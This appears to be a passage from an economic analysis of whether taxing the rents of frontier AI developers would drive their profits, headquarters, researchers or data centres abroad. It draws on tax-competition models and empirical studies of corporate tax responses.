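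Kane and Kern doubt that governments can usually measure location-specific rent, or that a single society can usually take the credit for it. Both doubts seem well founded for AI. To measure the rent, a tax authority would need to know what a company could earn in a country where it has never operated, and the company has an incentive to overstate that amount. The profit may also depend on researchers who trained in one country, chips from another and customers in a third.

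### The staying condition

A company stays if

(1 − home rate) × home rent ≥ (1 − foreign rate) × foreign rent − annualised moving cost

The normal return doesn't appear because both taxes are assumed to exempt it. The moving cost is a one-off expense converted into an equivalent yearly amount. At a discount rate of 10%, for example, a move that costs 50 is equivalent to paying 5 a year forever, or about 13 a year if the company expects to benefit from the move for only five years.

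Suppose a project earns a rent of 100 a year at home, the foreign tax rate is 15% and the annualised moving cost is 5. If the company could earn a rent of 80 abroad, it would keep 68 after tax and 63 after the cost of moving. It would therefore stay at a home tax rate of up to 37%, which leaves it at least 63. If it could earn the full 100 abroad, it would keep 80 after tax and moving costs, so it would stay only at a home rate of up to 20%.

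| Rent the company could earn abroad | Highest home rate if the foreign rate is 15% | Highest home rate if the foreign rate is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 80 | 37% | 25% |
| 60 | 54% | 45% |

The 15% is the rate of the global minimum tax, which exempts an amount based on payroll and tangible assets. Bares and colleagues treat that amount as the normal return, so on their reading the tax is roughly a 15% tax on rent.

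These calculations assume a tax based on where the work is done, which a company can avoid by moving the work. A tax based on where customers are would not affect the choice, because the company would owe it whether or not it moved.

A company that moves to save tax may gain much less than others lose. If it earns a rent of 100 at home, taxed at 40%, it keeps 60. If it moves and earns 80 abroad, it keeps 63 after foreign tax and moving costs. The company gains 3 and the foreign government gains 12, but the home government loses 40. The remaining 25 is waste, made up of 20 in rent that nobody earns any more and 5 in moving costs. Bares and colleagues similarly use the difference in value before tax to measure what society loses when taxes distort the choice of location.

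Profit shifting can make a company more willing to stay. Suppose a company earns a rent of 100 at home and can report 40 of it in a country with a 15% tax rate, at no cost and without moving any work. If the rent available abroad is 80, the highest home tax rate at which it would stay rises from 37% to about 52%. Bares and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments, because stopping profit shifting raises more tax from companies that stay but makes the country a less attractive place to do the actual work.

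### Clusters as a source of taxable rent

Baldwin and Krugman (2002), in *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization*, argue that clusters change how capital responds to taxes. Much of the theory of tax competition assumes that capital spreads smoothly between countries, so each increase in a country's tax rate drives some of it away. In Baldwin and Krugman's model, entrepreneurs can move between two regions, workers can't, and shipping manufactured goods between the regions is costly. An entrepreneur who joins the larger group of manufacturers has more customers nearby and pays less for goods, because fewer have to be shipped in, but also faces more local competition. Once shipping is cheap enough, the advantages outweigh the competition and all manufacturing gathers in one region, the core.

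Each entrepreneur in the core then earns more than they could by moving alone to the other region, the periphery. Let Ω be the ratio of real pre-tax income in the core to what a lone mover would earn in the periphery. Under the staying condition with no moving cost, nobody leaves as long as (1 − core tax rate) × Ω is at least 1 − periphery tax rate. For example, if a rent of 100 in the core would be 80 in the periphery, Ω is 1.25. If the periphery's tax rate is 15%, the core can then charge up to 32% without losing anyone.

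The core's government also has to consider whether the periphery would cut its tax rate. Suppose the periphery charges 25% today but would accept 15% to win the whole cluster. The core could charge 40% if the periphery kept its current rate, but charging that much would prompt the periphery to cut it. The core therefore charges only 32%, much as a monopolist sets a price just low enough to keep competitors out. For a country considering an AI rent tax, the foreign rate in the staying condition should therefore be the lowest that another government would offer a leading laboratory, which may be well below its published rate.

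Baldwin and Krugman conclude that both governments would be worse off if the two regions adopted a common tax rate between their existing ones. The core would have to cut a rate it wanted to raise, while the periphery would have to go above the rate it had chosen freely. A minimum rate just below the periphery's existing rate would work better, because it would prevent the periphery from offering the low rate that the core fears, without making the periphery worse off.

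Baldwin and Krugman support their model with European data from 1965 to 2000. Corporate tax revenue as a share of GDP stayed higher in Germany, France, Italy and the Benelux countries than in Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Greece, and the gap widened until the mid-1980s even as trade barriers fell. It later narrowed mainly because the share rose in the poorer group. This is weak evidence about tax rates, since revenue also rises when companies become more profitable, and Baldwin and Krugman themselves call the measure crude. *Race to the top or race to the bottom?* (López-Rodríguez, Martínez-López and Pociña-Sánchez, 2022) finds signs of taxable cluster rents in sufficiently large Spanish municipalities.

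The mechanism in the model fits AI poorly. The rent comes from saving on shipping costs, and it disappears when trade is completely free, because a company can then serve every customer equally well from anywhere. Near that point, the core has to tax less than the periphery to keep its industry. Selling access to an AI model over the internet is about as close to free trade as any business gets. If AI clusters generate taxable rent, it must come from something that still depends on distance, such as hiring and the informal exchange of ideas. Baldwin and Krugman expect their results to hold in many models of economic geography, but the size of the rent in AI is an empirical question.

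### How a cluster can tip

The forces that hold a cluster together can also make it leave suddenly. Baldwin and Krugman warn that if the tax rate goes too high, capital will leave, and the loss may be irreversible because the departures destroy the advantages that kept capital there.

Suppose six laboratories share a city. Each earns a rent of 70 from its own work plus 6 for each of the other five nearby, for a total of 100. The foreign rate is still 15% and the moving cost 5. A laboratory that left alone would earn 70 abroad and keep 54.5 after tax and the moving cost, so it stays at any home rate up to about 45%. Now suppose the home rate is 40% and one laboratory leaves anyway, perhaps because its founder wants to live elsewhere. The five that remain earn 94 each, while the next to leave would have one neighbour abroad and earn 76. It would now stay only at a home rate up to about 37%,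 so it leaves too. The limit for the remaining four then falls to about 26%, and they soon follow.

Cutting the tax afterwards would not bring the laboratories back. With all six abroad, each keeps 85. A laboratory that returned alone to a home country with no tax would earn 70 and pay 5 to move, so the government would have to offer it a subsidy of at least 20 a year.

Expectations can have the same effect without a first departure. If all six laboratories moved at once, each would earn 100 abroad, and any home rate above 20% would make the move worthwhile. At home rates between 20% and 45%, each laboratory does what it expects the others to do. The entrepreneurs in Baldwin and Krugman's model are too small and numerous to coordinate a move, but frontier AI has only a few developers, and some are so large that their departure would move a good part of the cluster.

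A cluster's growth can also move abroad while every existing laboratory stays. Forslid's *Tax competition and agglomeration* reports a recurrent finding that agglomeration weakens tax competition once firms have clustered. A team that doesn't yet exist is not part of a cluster, so starting it abroad would not separate it from established neighbours. A company might therefore keep its first laboratory where it is and open the second abroad. In the terms of Devereux and Hubbard's model, it would then have paid the fixed cost of learning how to operate there, so a third project would cost less to place in the same country.

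### Why expected taxes matter more for the next project

An existing laboratory is expensive to move, because its owner has to persuade staff to relocate and may have to abandon equipment or sell it at a loss. A new project without a site has almost nothing to move. Suppose the rent available abroad is 80, and the annualised moving cost is 30 for an existing laboratory and zero for a new project. The laboratory would stay at any home rate up to 62%, but the new project would go abroad at any rate above 32%. A government that watched only existing laboratories could therefore believe for years that a 40% tax was harmless.

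A company deciding where to put a new project considers the tax rate it expects to pay over the project's life. Suppose the home rate is 20%, but the company sees an even chance that it will rise to 60% soon after the project opens. The expected rate is then 40%, so a company that cares only about the average outcome would expect to keep 60 at home and 68 abroad. It would choose the foreign site even though today's rate is well below the 32% limit. Griffith and colleagues likewise describe companies as choosing a patent's location by the tax they expect to pay later, but they estimate the effect by assuming that companies expect current rates to last. That assumption would be hard to defend for AI companies in the United States, where proposals already include a levy of half their shares.

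A promise of low rates may not reassure investors, because the government has more reason to break it once they have spent their money. Shaviro points out that a country may have an interest in taxing high profits even if they are only quasi-rents and the tax discourages new innovation, because the country keeps the revenue, while the innovation would have benefited people all over the world.

Investors have the same reason to doubt that a low-tax country will keep its rate low. If the company in the last example expects the foreign rate to rise from 15% to 30% once its project is running, it would expect to keep 56 of the 80 it could earn there. The home country could then charge up to 44% and still keep the project.

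## How profits, investment and research have responded to corporate taxes

The staying condition gives the tax rate at which a company would leave a country, but calculating that rate requires knowing what the company could earn abroad and what the move would cost. Nobody has those figures for frontier AI developers, but economists have several decades of evidence on how companies responded to changes in ordinary corporate taxes. Most of those taxes fell partly on the normal return, so the evidence probably overstates how much investment a pure rent tax would stop altogether. It is more useful for judging how readily companies choose one place over another.

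### The tax semi-elasticity

Most studies report a tax semi-elasticity, which is the percentage change in an activity when the tax rate rises by one percentage point. If a country raises its rate from 30% to 31% and foreign investment there falls by 2.5%, the semi-elasticity is −2.5. The figures below omit the minus sign, as economists often do. With this convention, the semi-elasticity of an activity *K* is −∂ln(*K*)/∂*t*, where *t* is the tax rate written as a fraction. The effect compounds over larger tax changes, so with a semi-elasticity of 2.5, a ten-point rise reduces the activity by 22% rather than 25%.

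Some researchers instead measure the response to the share of profit a company keeps after tax. At a tax rate of 21%, the company keeps 79%, and cutting the rate by one point raises that share by about 1.3%. An elasticity of 0.79 with respect to that share therefore equals a semi-elasticity of about 1.

A semi-elasticity shows how much of an activity a country loses, but the lost activity may have stopped rather than moved abroad, so neither measure is a leakage rate.

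### Foreign investment

Foreign direct investment, the money that companies put into businesses they control in other countries, has been studied the most. Reviews of this research estimate the percentage by which investment falls when the tax rate rises by one percentage point. De Mooij and Ederveen's first review, *Taxation and Foreign Direct Investment* (2003), covered 25 studies and found a median of 3.3. Their later review, *What a difference does it make?* (2006), covered 427 estimates and found a median of 2.91 and a mean of 3.72, but only slightly more than half of the estimates were statistically significant. Feld and Heckemeyer's *FDI and Taxation* (2011) found a median of 2.49 across 704 estimates, and an average of 2.55 when more precise estimates counted for more. It also found signs of publication bias, meaning that researchers or journals had favoured statistically significant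 results.

Foreign direct investment is a financial flow, so a semi-elasticity of about 2.5 does not mean that 2.5% of a country's factories and laboratories leave for each point of tax. De Mooij and Ederveen cite an OECD estimate that mergers and acquisitions made up around 80% of foreign direct investment among member countries in 2000. An acquisition changes who owns a laboratory but may not change where anyone works. Foreign acquisitions can even increase when the local tax rate rises, because a buyer whose home country credits taxes paid abroad may care less about a high local rate than a domestic owner does.

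Studies of individual companies generally find smaller effects. In the working-paper version of their review, Feld and Heckemeyer (2009) reported a mean effect of 2.9 for studies that followed countries' total investment over time, but only 1.0 for studies that followed how much capital individual companies invested. Studies of where companies chose to locate had a mean of 2.0, but with a standard deviation of 5.0, so the average is little help in predicting any particular choice.

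Location studies help to settle which tax rate matters. In an early study of American multinationals choosing between Britain, France and Germany from 1980 to 1994, Devereux and Griffith found that the effective average tax rate influenced the choice, while the marginal rate, which applies to a barely worthwhile investment, did not. Feld and Heckemeyer report that Buettner and Ruf also found no response to the marginal rate among German multinationals in 18 countries, although the statutory rate predicted location better than the effective average rate did. Both results fit the theory that a company chooses a location by the total tax it would pay there.

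The response to corporate taxes may also have weakened. The OECD paper *How does corporate taxation affect business investment?* finds that investment still falls as effective tax rates rise, but significantly less than it did before the global financial crisis. This finding covers all business investment, including by companies that never considered another country.

### Reported profits

Besides licensing, companies can shift profit by having a subsidiary in a high-tax country borrow from a sister company and deduct the interest. *Multinationals' Profit Response to Tax Differentials* (Heckemeyer and Overesch, 2013) gathered 238 estimates of how reported profits respond to tax differences between countries. The estimates ranged from −5.91 to 24.30 and averaged 1.55. After adjusting for weaknesses in the underlying studies, the paper put the semi-elasticity at about 0.8, and the published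 version (2017), which covered 27 studies, kept that figure. Heckemeyer and Overesch attribute most of the shifting to licensing and the prices companies charge their own subsidiaries, and a smaller part to loans.

*International Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Beer, de Mooij and Liu, 2018) drew on 402 estimates from 37 papers and found a semi-elasticity of about 1, rising to about 1.5 for the most recent years. The central estimate of about 1 controls for the assets and staff a company has in each country, which isolates the movement of profit on paper. Without those controls, the estimate rises to 1.4 because it also includes profit lost when the business itself shrinks.

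The reviews' figures for investment (2.5) and reported profit (1) cannot show which is more mobile, because the first is a percentage of a volatile financial flow and the second is a percentage of the profit of companies that stayed. In *Profit Shifting and International Tax Reforms*, Ferrari, Laffitte and colleagues (2022) estimated both responses in a single model and found that paper profits were three times as responsive as the tax base.

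Responses to corporate taxes also differ widely between countries. For *Corporate tax responsiveness varies across countries*, Patel, Bilicka and Seegert (2026) coordinated researchers who had access to confidential company tax returns in 16 countries. Companies pay tax on profits but not on losses, so those that can adjust their figures tend to cluster around zero taxable income. Patel and colleagues used the size of that cluster to estimate an average elasticity of 0.79, meaning that taxable income rises by about 0.79% when the share of profit a company keeps after tax rises by 1%. Estimates for individual countries ranged from near zero to almost two, and features of the tax system, such as the treatment of losses and corporate groups, explained about half of the variation. The method captures any adjustment to taxable income, including changes in the timing of deductions, and observes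 it only among companies close to breaking even, so it provides very little evidence about where a highly profitable company would build its next laboratory.

### Establishments in American states

The United States offers a better test of whether actual work moves, because each state sets its own taxes and many companies operate in several states. *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity* (Giroud and Rauh, 2019) used census records from 1977 to 2011 for companies with at least 100 employees and operations in two or more states. Some of these companies pay corporate income tax, while in others, such as partnerships, the owners pay personal income tax on the profits instead. Only the companies that pay corporate tax responded when it rose. If a weak local economy had caused the response, both kinds of company should have shrunk.

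When a state raised its corporate tax rate by one point, those companies reduced their number of establishments in the state by about 0.5%, and employees per establishment fell by a similar proportion. About half of the lost activity reappeared in other states where the same companies operated. This leakage rate of roughly 50% is well above the average of about 14% in studies of carbon and trade, and it would be higher if it included any growth among competitors and any work that went abroad. However, moving to another state is much easier than moving abroad.

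Governments often change taxes in response to the state of the economy, which could still distort the results. Giroud and Rauh therefore examined 161 tax changes of more than one percentage point and separated out those made to close an inherited deficit or pursue a long-term aim. The effects were about the same size. Half of the short-run response came in the year of the change and the rest in the next year, but the elasticity over ten years was more than twice as large.

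The response also depended on how states divided a company's profit. Each state calculates its share with a formula based on how much of the company's property, payroll and sales are in that state. Companies moved most when property and payroll carried more weight, because moving them then saved more tax. A formula based on sales did not always remove the incentive, because some states also claim profit from sales to places where the company owes no tax, so its tax still depends on where it operates.

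### The end of Puerto Rico's tax break

Section 936 of the US tax code allowed American companies to earn profits in Puerto Rico almost free of federal tax. A drug company could develop a drug on the mainland, deduct the cost there, and assign the patent to its Puerto Rican affiliate, which collected the royalties untaxed. Most of the companies that used the break were large, profitable and research-intensive, so the profits it covered were much like the mobile rents an AI developer might earn. Congress began phasing it out in 1996.

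*Unintended Consequences of Eliminating Tax Havens* (Suárez Serrato, 2018) compared the affected companies with similar ones that had not used section 936. The two groups had been on similar paths before the repeal, which raised the affected companies' effective tax rates by about 5 to 6 percentage points relative to the others. The affected companies cut their worldwide investment by 10%, which implies a semi-elasticity of 1.77, and their US employment, excluding Puerto Rico, by 6.7%. The repeal did not change the tax rate on the mainland, but it made investing there more expensive because companies could no longer report mainland profits in Puerto Rico.

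The study shows that a tax on mobile rent can affect real work, but it is less clear how much of that work went abroad. Suárez Serrato reports that the affected companies' foreign share of investment rose by 12%. If that means 12% of the share's previous level, investment abroad barely changed, because total investment fell to 0.90 of its previous level and 0.90 × 1.12 is 1.008. Nearly all of the lost American investment then stopped rather than moving abroad. If it means 12 percentage points, a company that had invested 70 at home and 30 abroad would now invest about 52 at home and 38 abroad, a leakage rate of 44%. Suárez Serrato writes "percentage points" elsewhere when that is the meaning, which favours the first reading.

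Larger numbers from the same research still circulate. The original abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is eliminating corporate tax havens such a good idea?* (2018), gave a 38% fall in domestic investment and a loss of 1.0 million jobs. The 2019 revision leads with the smaller company-level results. It also finds that counties with many affected companies had slower job growth for 15 years and lost nearly four other jobs for each one those companies cut.

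### Patents and research

Patents respond to tax. Among the studies that Beer and colleagues review, one finds that a one-percentage-point rise in a country's corporate tax rate reduces the probability that a European multinational will apply for a patent there by about 3.5%. Another finds a semi-elasticity of 1.9 for patents and 6.2 for trademarks. Beer and colleagues suggest that patents are less mobile than trademarks because companies tend to keep patents near the research behind them.

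A patent box taxes income from patents at a reduced rate, such as the 10% Britain has offered since 2013. Two studies found no evidence that research automatically follows patents to countries with these boxes. Alstadsæter and colleagues (2018), in *Patent boxes design, patents location, and local R&D*, studied the 2,000 companies that spend most on research worldwide. Patent boxes attracted patents, especially valuable ones, but larger tax advantages were associated with less local inventive activity. This association was weaker where the government required companies to develop the patented technology locally. Gaessler, Hall and Harhoff (2021), in *Should there be lower taxes on patent income?*, found that the boxes had a small effect on transfers of patents and none on invention in the countries that introduced them.

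Since 2015 an international standard has limited patent-box relief according to how much of the underlying research the company itself carried out, so a company that wants the low rate may have to move some researchers as well as profits. *Firms' real and reporting responses to taxation* (Lester and Olbert, 2025), the newest review of the field, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which companies may choose a location first and shift profits there later, or shift profits first and then add staff and investment to justify them. Existing research doesn't show which is more common.

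Tax credits for research have a much more direct effect, because they make each additional dollar of research spending cheaper. In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, Wilson (2009) compared research spending in American states that introduced such credits at different times. In the long run, a 1% fall in the after-tax cost of research within a state raised research there by about 2.5%, while a 1% fall in the cost in other states reduced it by about the same amount. Nearly all of one state's gain therefore came from other states, and the credits did little to raise the national total.

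Wilson's results are the strongest evidence that companies will move research for tax reasons, though a research credit changes the cost of each additional experiment and a rent tax does not. The greater danger may be that another country offers research credits just as the first introduces its rent tax. Wilson's results also come from moves within one country, perhaps often between laboratories that a company already owned.

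### The North Sea levy

Britain introduced the Energy Profits Levy in May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up oil and gas prices. The levy came on top of an existing 40% tax on North Sea profits. It taxes the rent from oil and gas fields, which cannot move, but the companies that own them can make their next investments in Norway or the Gulf of Mexico.

The tax rate and the investment allowances each changed twice within three years. The last row of the table shows what a company would gain from spending £100 on a project that brings in receipts worth £150 in today's money. These figures apply if the company has enough other North Sea profits to use its deductions at once and tax rates then stay the same.

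| | Before the levy | May 2022 | January 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tax rate on profit | 40% | 65% | 75% | 78% |
| Tax saved by investing £100 | £46.25 | £91.25 | £91.40 | £84.25 |
| Company's gain from the project | £36.25 | £43.75 | £28.90 | £17.25 |

In its first form, the levy made the project more attractive, because the company put up only £8.75 of its own money and kept 35% of the receipts. By November 2024 the company's gain had fallen to £17.25, less than half of what it was before the levy, and an overseas project worth £20 after tax would have been better. But marginal projects were still easier to justify than before the levy, since the company would have broken even on receipts worth only £72 for each £100 spent, compared with £90 previously. The tax system was subsidising weak projects while taking much more from strong ones, so a company had reason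 both to drill another well in a field it already owned and to look abroad for its next large project.

Companies may not have believed that the rates would last. The government first planned to end the levy in 2025, then postponed this to 2028, 2029 and finally 2030. A company with no other North Sea profits also had to carry its deductions forward, which made them worth less. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, expected the November 2024 changes to reduce the industry's capital spending by about a quarter, but nobody has yet cleanly measured the levy's effect.

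The industry claims larger effects. Offshore Energies UK, its trade association, has linked the levy to the loss of about 1,000 jobs a month. Harbour Energy, a large North Sea producer, blamed the levy for job cuts and for reducing its 2022 profit from about $2.5 billion before tax to $8 million after tax, although most of the levy charge was an accounting provision for future tax. But British oil production had already fallen by around 70% between 1999 and 2021. Prices dropped after 2022, the government stopped issuing licences for new fields, and court rulings held up some existing projects. Harbour later bought a large portfolio of fields in Norway and elsewhere, but this is weak evidence that any drilling moved, because someone else would otherwise have operated those fields.

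Norway also taxes oil profits at 78%, and investment there reached record levels while British companies were complaining most. Norway has better geology, and temporary tax relief from 2020 helped. But it has also kept its headline rate stable for decades and pays companies the tax value of their losses in cash. The comparison suggests that the tax rate alone explains little of Britain's trouble.

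### Would capital flee?

Two economists interviewed for Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* disagree about whether raising capital taxes requires global coordination. Spencer Bastani, of a Swedish institute for labour-market research, argues that governments would have to raise these taxes substantially if AI reduced workers' share of income, but he expects capital to leave if countries don't coordinate. Bret Bogenschneider, a professor of accounting at Texas A&M University Kingsville, thinks coordination is unnecessary. He points out that high-tax countries already have much more economic activity and capital than low-tax ones. He adds that a company that keeps reinvesting has little taxable income because it can deduct the cost.

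Bogenschneider's correlation is real, but it doesn't show that high taxes are harmless. Large markets, skilled workers and good courts attract companies, which lets countries that have them charge more tax. Germany might have even more investment with a lower rate. Testing this requires a change in the tax rate while the country's other advantages stay the same. Giroud and Rauh studied such changes in American states and found that business activity fell when taxes rose.

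There is better support for the weaker claim that a country could lose some multinational investment without its whole economy noticeably suffering. In *Do corporate tax cuts boost economic growth?*, Gechert and Heimberger (2021) combined 441 estimates from 42 studies. After correcting for a tendency to publish results that favoured tax cuts, they could not rule out that corporate taxes have no effect on growth. But frontier AI development is such a small part of any economy that a country could lose much of it without changing the growth estimates.

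The point about deductions holds for marginal investments, but deductions don't remove the tax on rent. A company comparing two countries will expect to collect profits eventually rather than reinvest everything forever. Bastani's "flee" is too strong for what researchers have measured. At the central estimate, more than three quarters of foreign investment would remain after a ten-percentage-point tax rise.

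### What a ten-point rise might do to AI

The estimates imply quite different losses from a ten-point increase in an ordinary corporate tax:

| What responds | Fall per point | Fall after ten points |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct investment (Feld and Heckemeyer) | 2.5% | 22% |
| Reported profit, for a given amount of real activity (Beer and colleagues) | 1 to 1.5% | 10 to 14% |
| Worldwide investment by companies that lost section 936 (Suárez Serrato) | 1.8% | 16% |
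| Establishments in a US state, in the short run (Giroud and Rauh) | 0.5% | 5% |

A ten-point rent tax would be a smaller burden. In the earlier example of two $10 billion models, it would take $0.18 billion of the strong project's $3 billion profit, equivalent to six points on an ordinary profit tax. At a semi-elasticity of 2.5, that would reduce foreign investment in such projects by about 14%. For the weak project, the tax would be equivalent to less than one point and would reduce investment by about 2%. These figures are only a starting point because they describe foreign companies deciding whether to invest in a country, whereas the leading American developers would be deciding whether to leave their own.

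Several features of AI could make the response larger. Frontier developers hope for exceptionally high profits, so they would face a higher average tax rate than most of the companies in these studies. Customers can use a model over the internet from almost anywhere, and Giroud and Rauh found the strongest responses in industries that sell across regions and can move easily. AI developers may also need far more computing capacity every year, whereas a steelmaker rarely builds a new mill, so a much larger share of their investment goes to projects whose sites haven't been chosen. A large tax cut for data centres elsewhere could then draw away a good share of the new capacity.

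Other features of AI development could make the response to taxes smaller. A developer that is losing money owes no profit tax today, and may care more about building its next model quickly than about a tax it might pay in five years. One study that Feld and Heckemeyer review found that taxes deter American companies less in high-income countries, perhaps because infrastructure or the clustering of firms there compensates for them. The difference between trademarks and patents also suggests a smaller response, since a developer's most valuable work still depends on a particular group of researchers.

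Averages are also a poor guide to an industry with so few companies. Suppose five developers are each planning one new project, and a tax gives each project a 20% chance of going abroad. The expected loss is one project. If the developers decide independently, the country has about a one-in-three chance of losing no projects and a one-in-four chance of losing two or more. If each developer prefers to be near the others, both outcomes become more likely.

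## Which parts of frontier AI development can move

Studies of other industries usually follow a whole factory or investment, which either stays or moves, but a frontier AI developer can split its work between countries. It might train a model in Texas, run copies in Ireland, employ researchers in London and hold the rights through a subsidiary elsewhere. Moving one of these parts saves tax only if the tax depends on where that part is. For example, a tax on data-centre electricity gives a company a reason to move its computers but not its researchers. A wealth tax gives a founder a reason to move abroad, but the laboratory can stay.

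| Part | What ties it down | Rough time to move |
|---|---|---|
| Reported profit and rights to models | Rules on prices between sister companies | Months |
| Legal headquarters | Tax law and the home government's consent | Months, or longer for a large company |
| Owners | Homes, families and residence tests | Weeks to months |
| Research staff | Colleagues, families and visas | Months for a team, years for a cluster |
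| Training computers | Power, chips and permits | One to three years for a new site |
| Computers that serve users | Distance to customers and data laws | Days, if capacity is available |

### Profit and the rights to models

The main obstacle to selling a model's rights to a foreign subsidiary is that tax authorities expect the subsidiary to pay what an unrelated buyer would. Nobody knows that price for a model still in training, so a company has a reason to transfer the rights early, while it can still argue that they are worth little. Models also become outdated quickly, so the transfer would need to cover later versions to save much tax.

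American companies currently have little to gain from shifting profit abroad. The leading model developers have no profit to shift yet, and the profitable technology companies already pay far less than the 21% federal rate. Ramzanali cites effective federal rates of 1.4% for Amazon, 2.4% for Microsoft, 3.6% for Meta and 7.9% for Alphabet. A company that pays 2% at home would lose money by reporting its profit in a country that charges 15%. An additional tax on rents could make shifting worthwhile once profits outgrow the deductions for new investment, and companies would then probably shift profit as readily as the earlier estimates suggest.

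### Headquarters and the case of Manus

A company can easily move its headquarters within the United States, as the data-analysis company Palantir recently did from Denver to Miami, but moving its legal home abroad is harder. Since 2004, American tax law has generally treated a company that does so as still American if its former shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent and the group has no substantial business in the new country. To avoid this, a developer worth $800 billion might have to merge with a foreign company worth more than $200 billion. A start-up can instead choose a foreign parent while it still has few assets.

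Manus, a start-up founded in China, shows how fast a small AI company can leave. It makes an AI agent for tasks such as market research and coding. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), Manus raised $75 million in May 2025 in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, where its parent company re-incorporated to get round American limits on investment in Chinese AI. Meta bought it in late December for more than $2 billion.

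Manus had little to move because it built its agent on models that other companies had trained and had no large training site to replace. It also left to get access to foreign money, not to pay less tax.

But moving to Singapore did not stop China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, from ordering Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. From the beginning of June 2026, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and warned that some users might lose data, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

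Singapore did not object when China blocked the Meta-Manus deal. Its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that a company's home government decides whether it may move to Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). A host country that takes this view offers a departing developer limited protection.

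China's order reversed the sale but not the company's move, so it is better evidence that a home government can reduce the reward for leaving than that it can bring the work back. China also acted on national security grounds. The United States has broad powers over technology exports and foreign investment, but using them against a company that left to save tax would be different and easier to contest. The threat of such action would matter most to founders who hope to sell their company or list its shares in the country they are leaving.

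### Owners and California's billionaire tax

California's Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of residents with at least $1 billion. *PROP 40*, a Hoover Institution analysis critical of the measure, explains that the tax applied to billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, 77 days after supporters filed the measure. Billionaires who wanted to avoid the tax had to leave before that date, and one who left in February would still have owed the full amount.

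In *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*, Munis (2026) counted six reported departures among 214 billionaires. But the six would have owed about $27 billion, and the Hoover Institution estimated that they took with them close to 30% of the wealth the measure would have taxed. Most of that wealth belonged to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Supporters of the tax replied that nobody could really change their legal residence in 77 days, and expected the state to win the resulting disputes. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he had never thought of leaving over the tax, according to Fortune (2026).

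Voters rejected the measure in November 2026, so the courts never had to settle the matter. The main group opposing it had raised $333.1 million, including $102 million from Brin, according to ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026). The union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026).

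Google's founders moved their homes out of California, along with the companies that manage their own money. Brin closed about 15 of these companies or moved them to Nevada, and Page made about 45 inactive or moved them out of the state, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google founders move business interests, avoiding California 'billionaire tax'* (2026). Both remained on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Brin also stayed involved in Google's AI work after leaving. In April 2026 he told hundreds of employees at a staff meeting that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had to move faster, according to Reuters' *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*.

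Google's research does not appear to have followed its founders. *Larry Page and Sergey Brin splash $225 million in Miami property* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that the company enlarged its Miami office from about 10,000 square feet to about 45,000. Fox Business' *Google expands Miami office as co-founders flee California for South Florida* instead describes the 45,000 square feet as an addition, and cites a Bloomberg report that the founders' house purchases were part of the reason for the expansion. At 150 square feet per person, 45,000 square feet holds 300 people, while Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, has tens of thousands.

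This is weak evidence that AI research would stay where it is under a rent tax. Proposition 40 taxed people according to where they lived, so moving a laboratory out of California would have saved its owners nothing. It has also been less than a year, and the Hoover Institution expects founders to shift their companies' growth elsewhere slowly, as it believes happened at Tesla and Oracle. Still, the departures show that even the prospect of a tax can move what is easy to move.

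Economists disagree about how much income tax the state would have lost. The Hoover Institution expected the measure to cost California a net $25 billion in the long run. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) estimated that the measure could raise about $100 billion with comparatively minor losses of income tax. (Saez advised on the measure.) The two sides differ mainly over how many billionaires would leave and how much tax those billionaires would have paid if they had stayed. Neither estimate measures where research is done.

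### Research staff

Researchers can change employers much faster than a laboratory can move abroad. In one week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that employees gave reasons for such departures that included aggressive recruitment, frustration at falling behind, and the hope of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public. Tax was not among these reasons, but a rent tax would lower the value of a developer's shares, so a competitor in an untaxed country could offer researchers more valuable ones.

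A whole team is harder to move, because its members have partners with jobs, children in school and, often, visas tied to one country. DeepMind's main research base, for example, was still in London twelve years after Google, a California company, bought it in 2014.

A company can move control of its research without moving the researchers. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who is based in London, stepped down as chief executive of DeepMind, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in Mountain View, took over daily operations. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was shifting to California. Google disputed this and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. If the engineers are right, control of Google's AI research was moving towards California even though Google's founders had just left the state.

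A tax authority would find such a shift hard to classify. The same people might run the same experiments in London while someone in California chose the projects and allocated the computers. The work would count as having moved under a tax based on where managers make decisions, but not under one based on payroll.

### What state tax exemptions reveal about data centres

Data centres employ few people relative to their cost, so a company choosing a site has fewer staff to persuade to move. American states have competed for them mainly by waiving sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and generators. The exemption is worth a lot because data centres replace their computers every few years. Virginia's exemption covers replacements too, and runs until 2035, or until 2040 or 2050 for operators that invest enough, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

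Estimates of the share of data centres these exemptions attract range from nearly all to less than a third. A 2019 review for Virginia's legislature concluded that 90% of the investment would not have come without the exemption. A later study for the State of Georgia assumed the same figure, taking it from Virginia, though TIME reported it as the Georgia study's finding. The two figures are therefore one estimate, from a state with unusually many data centres.

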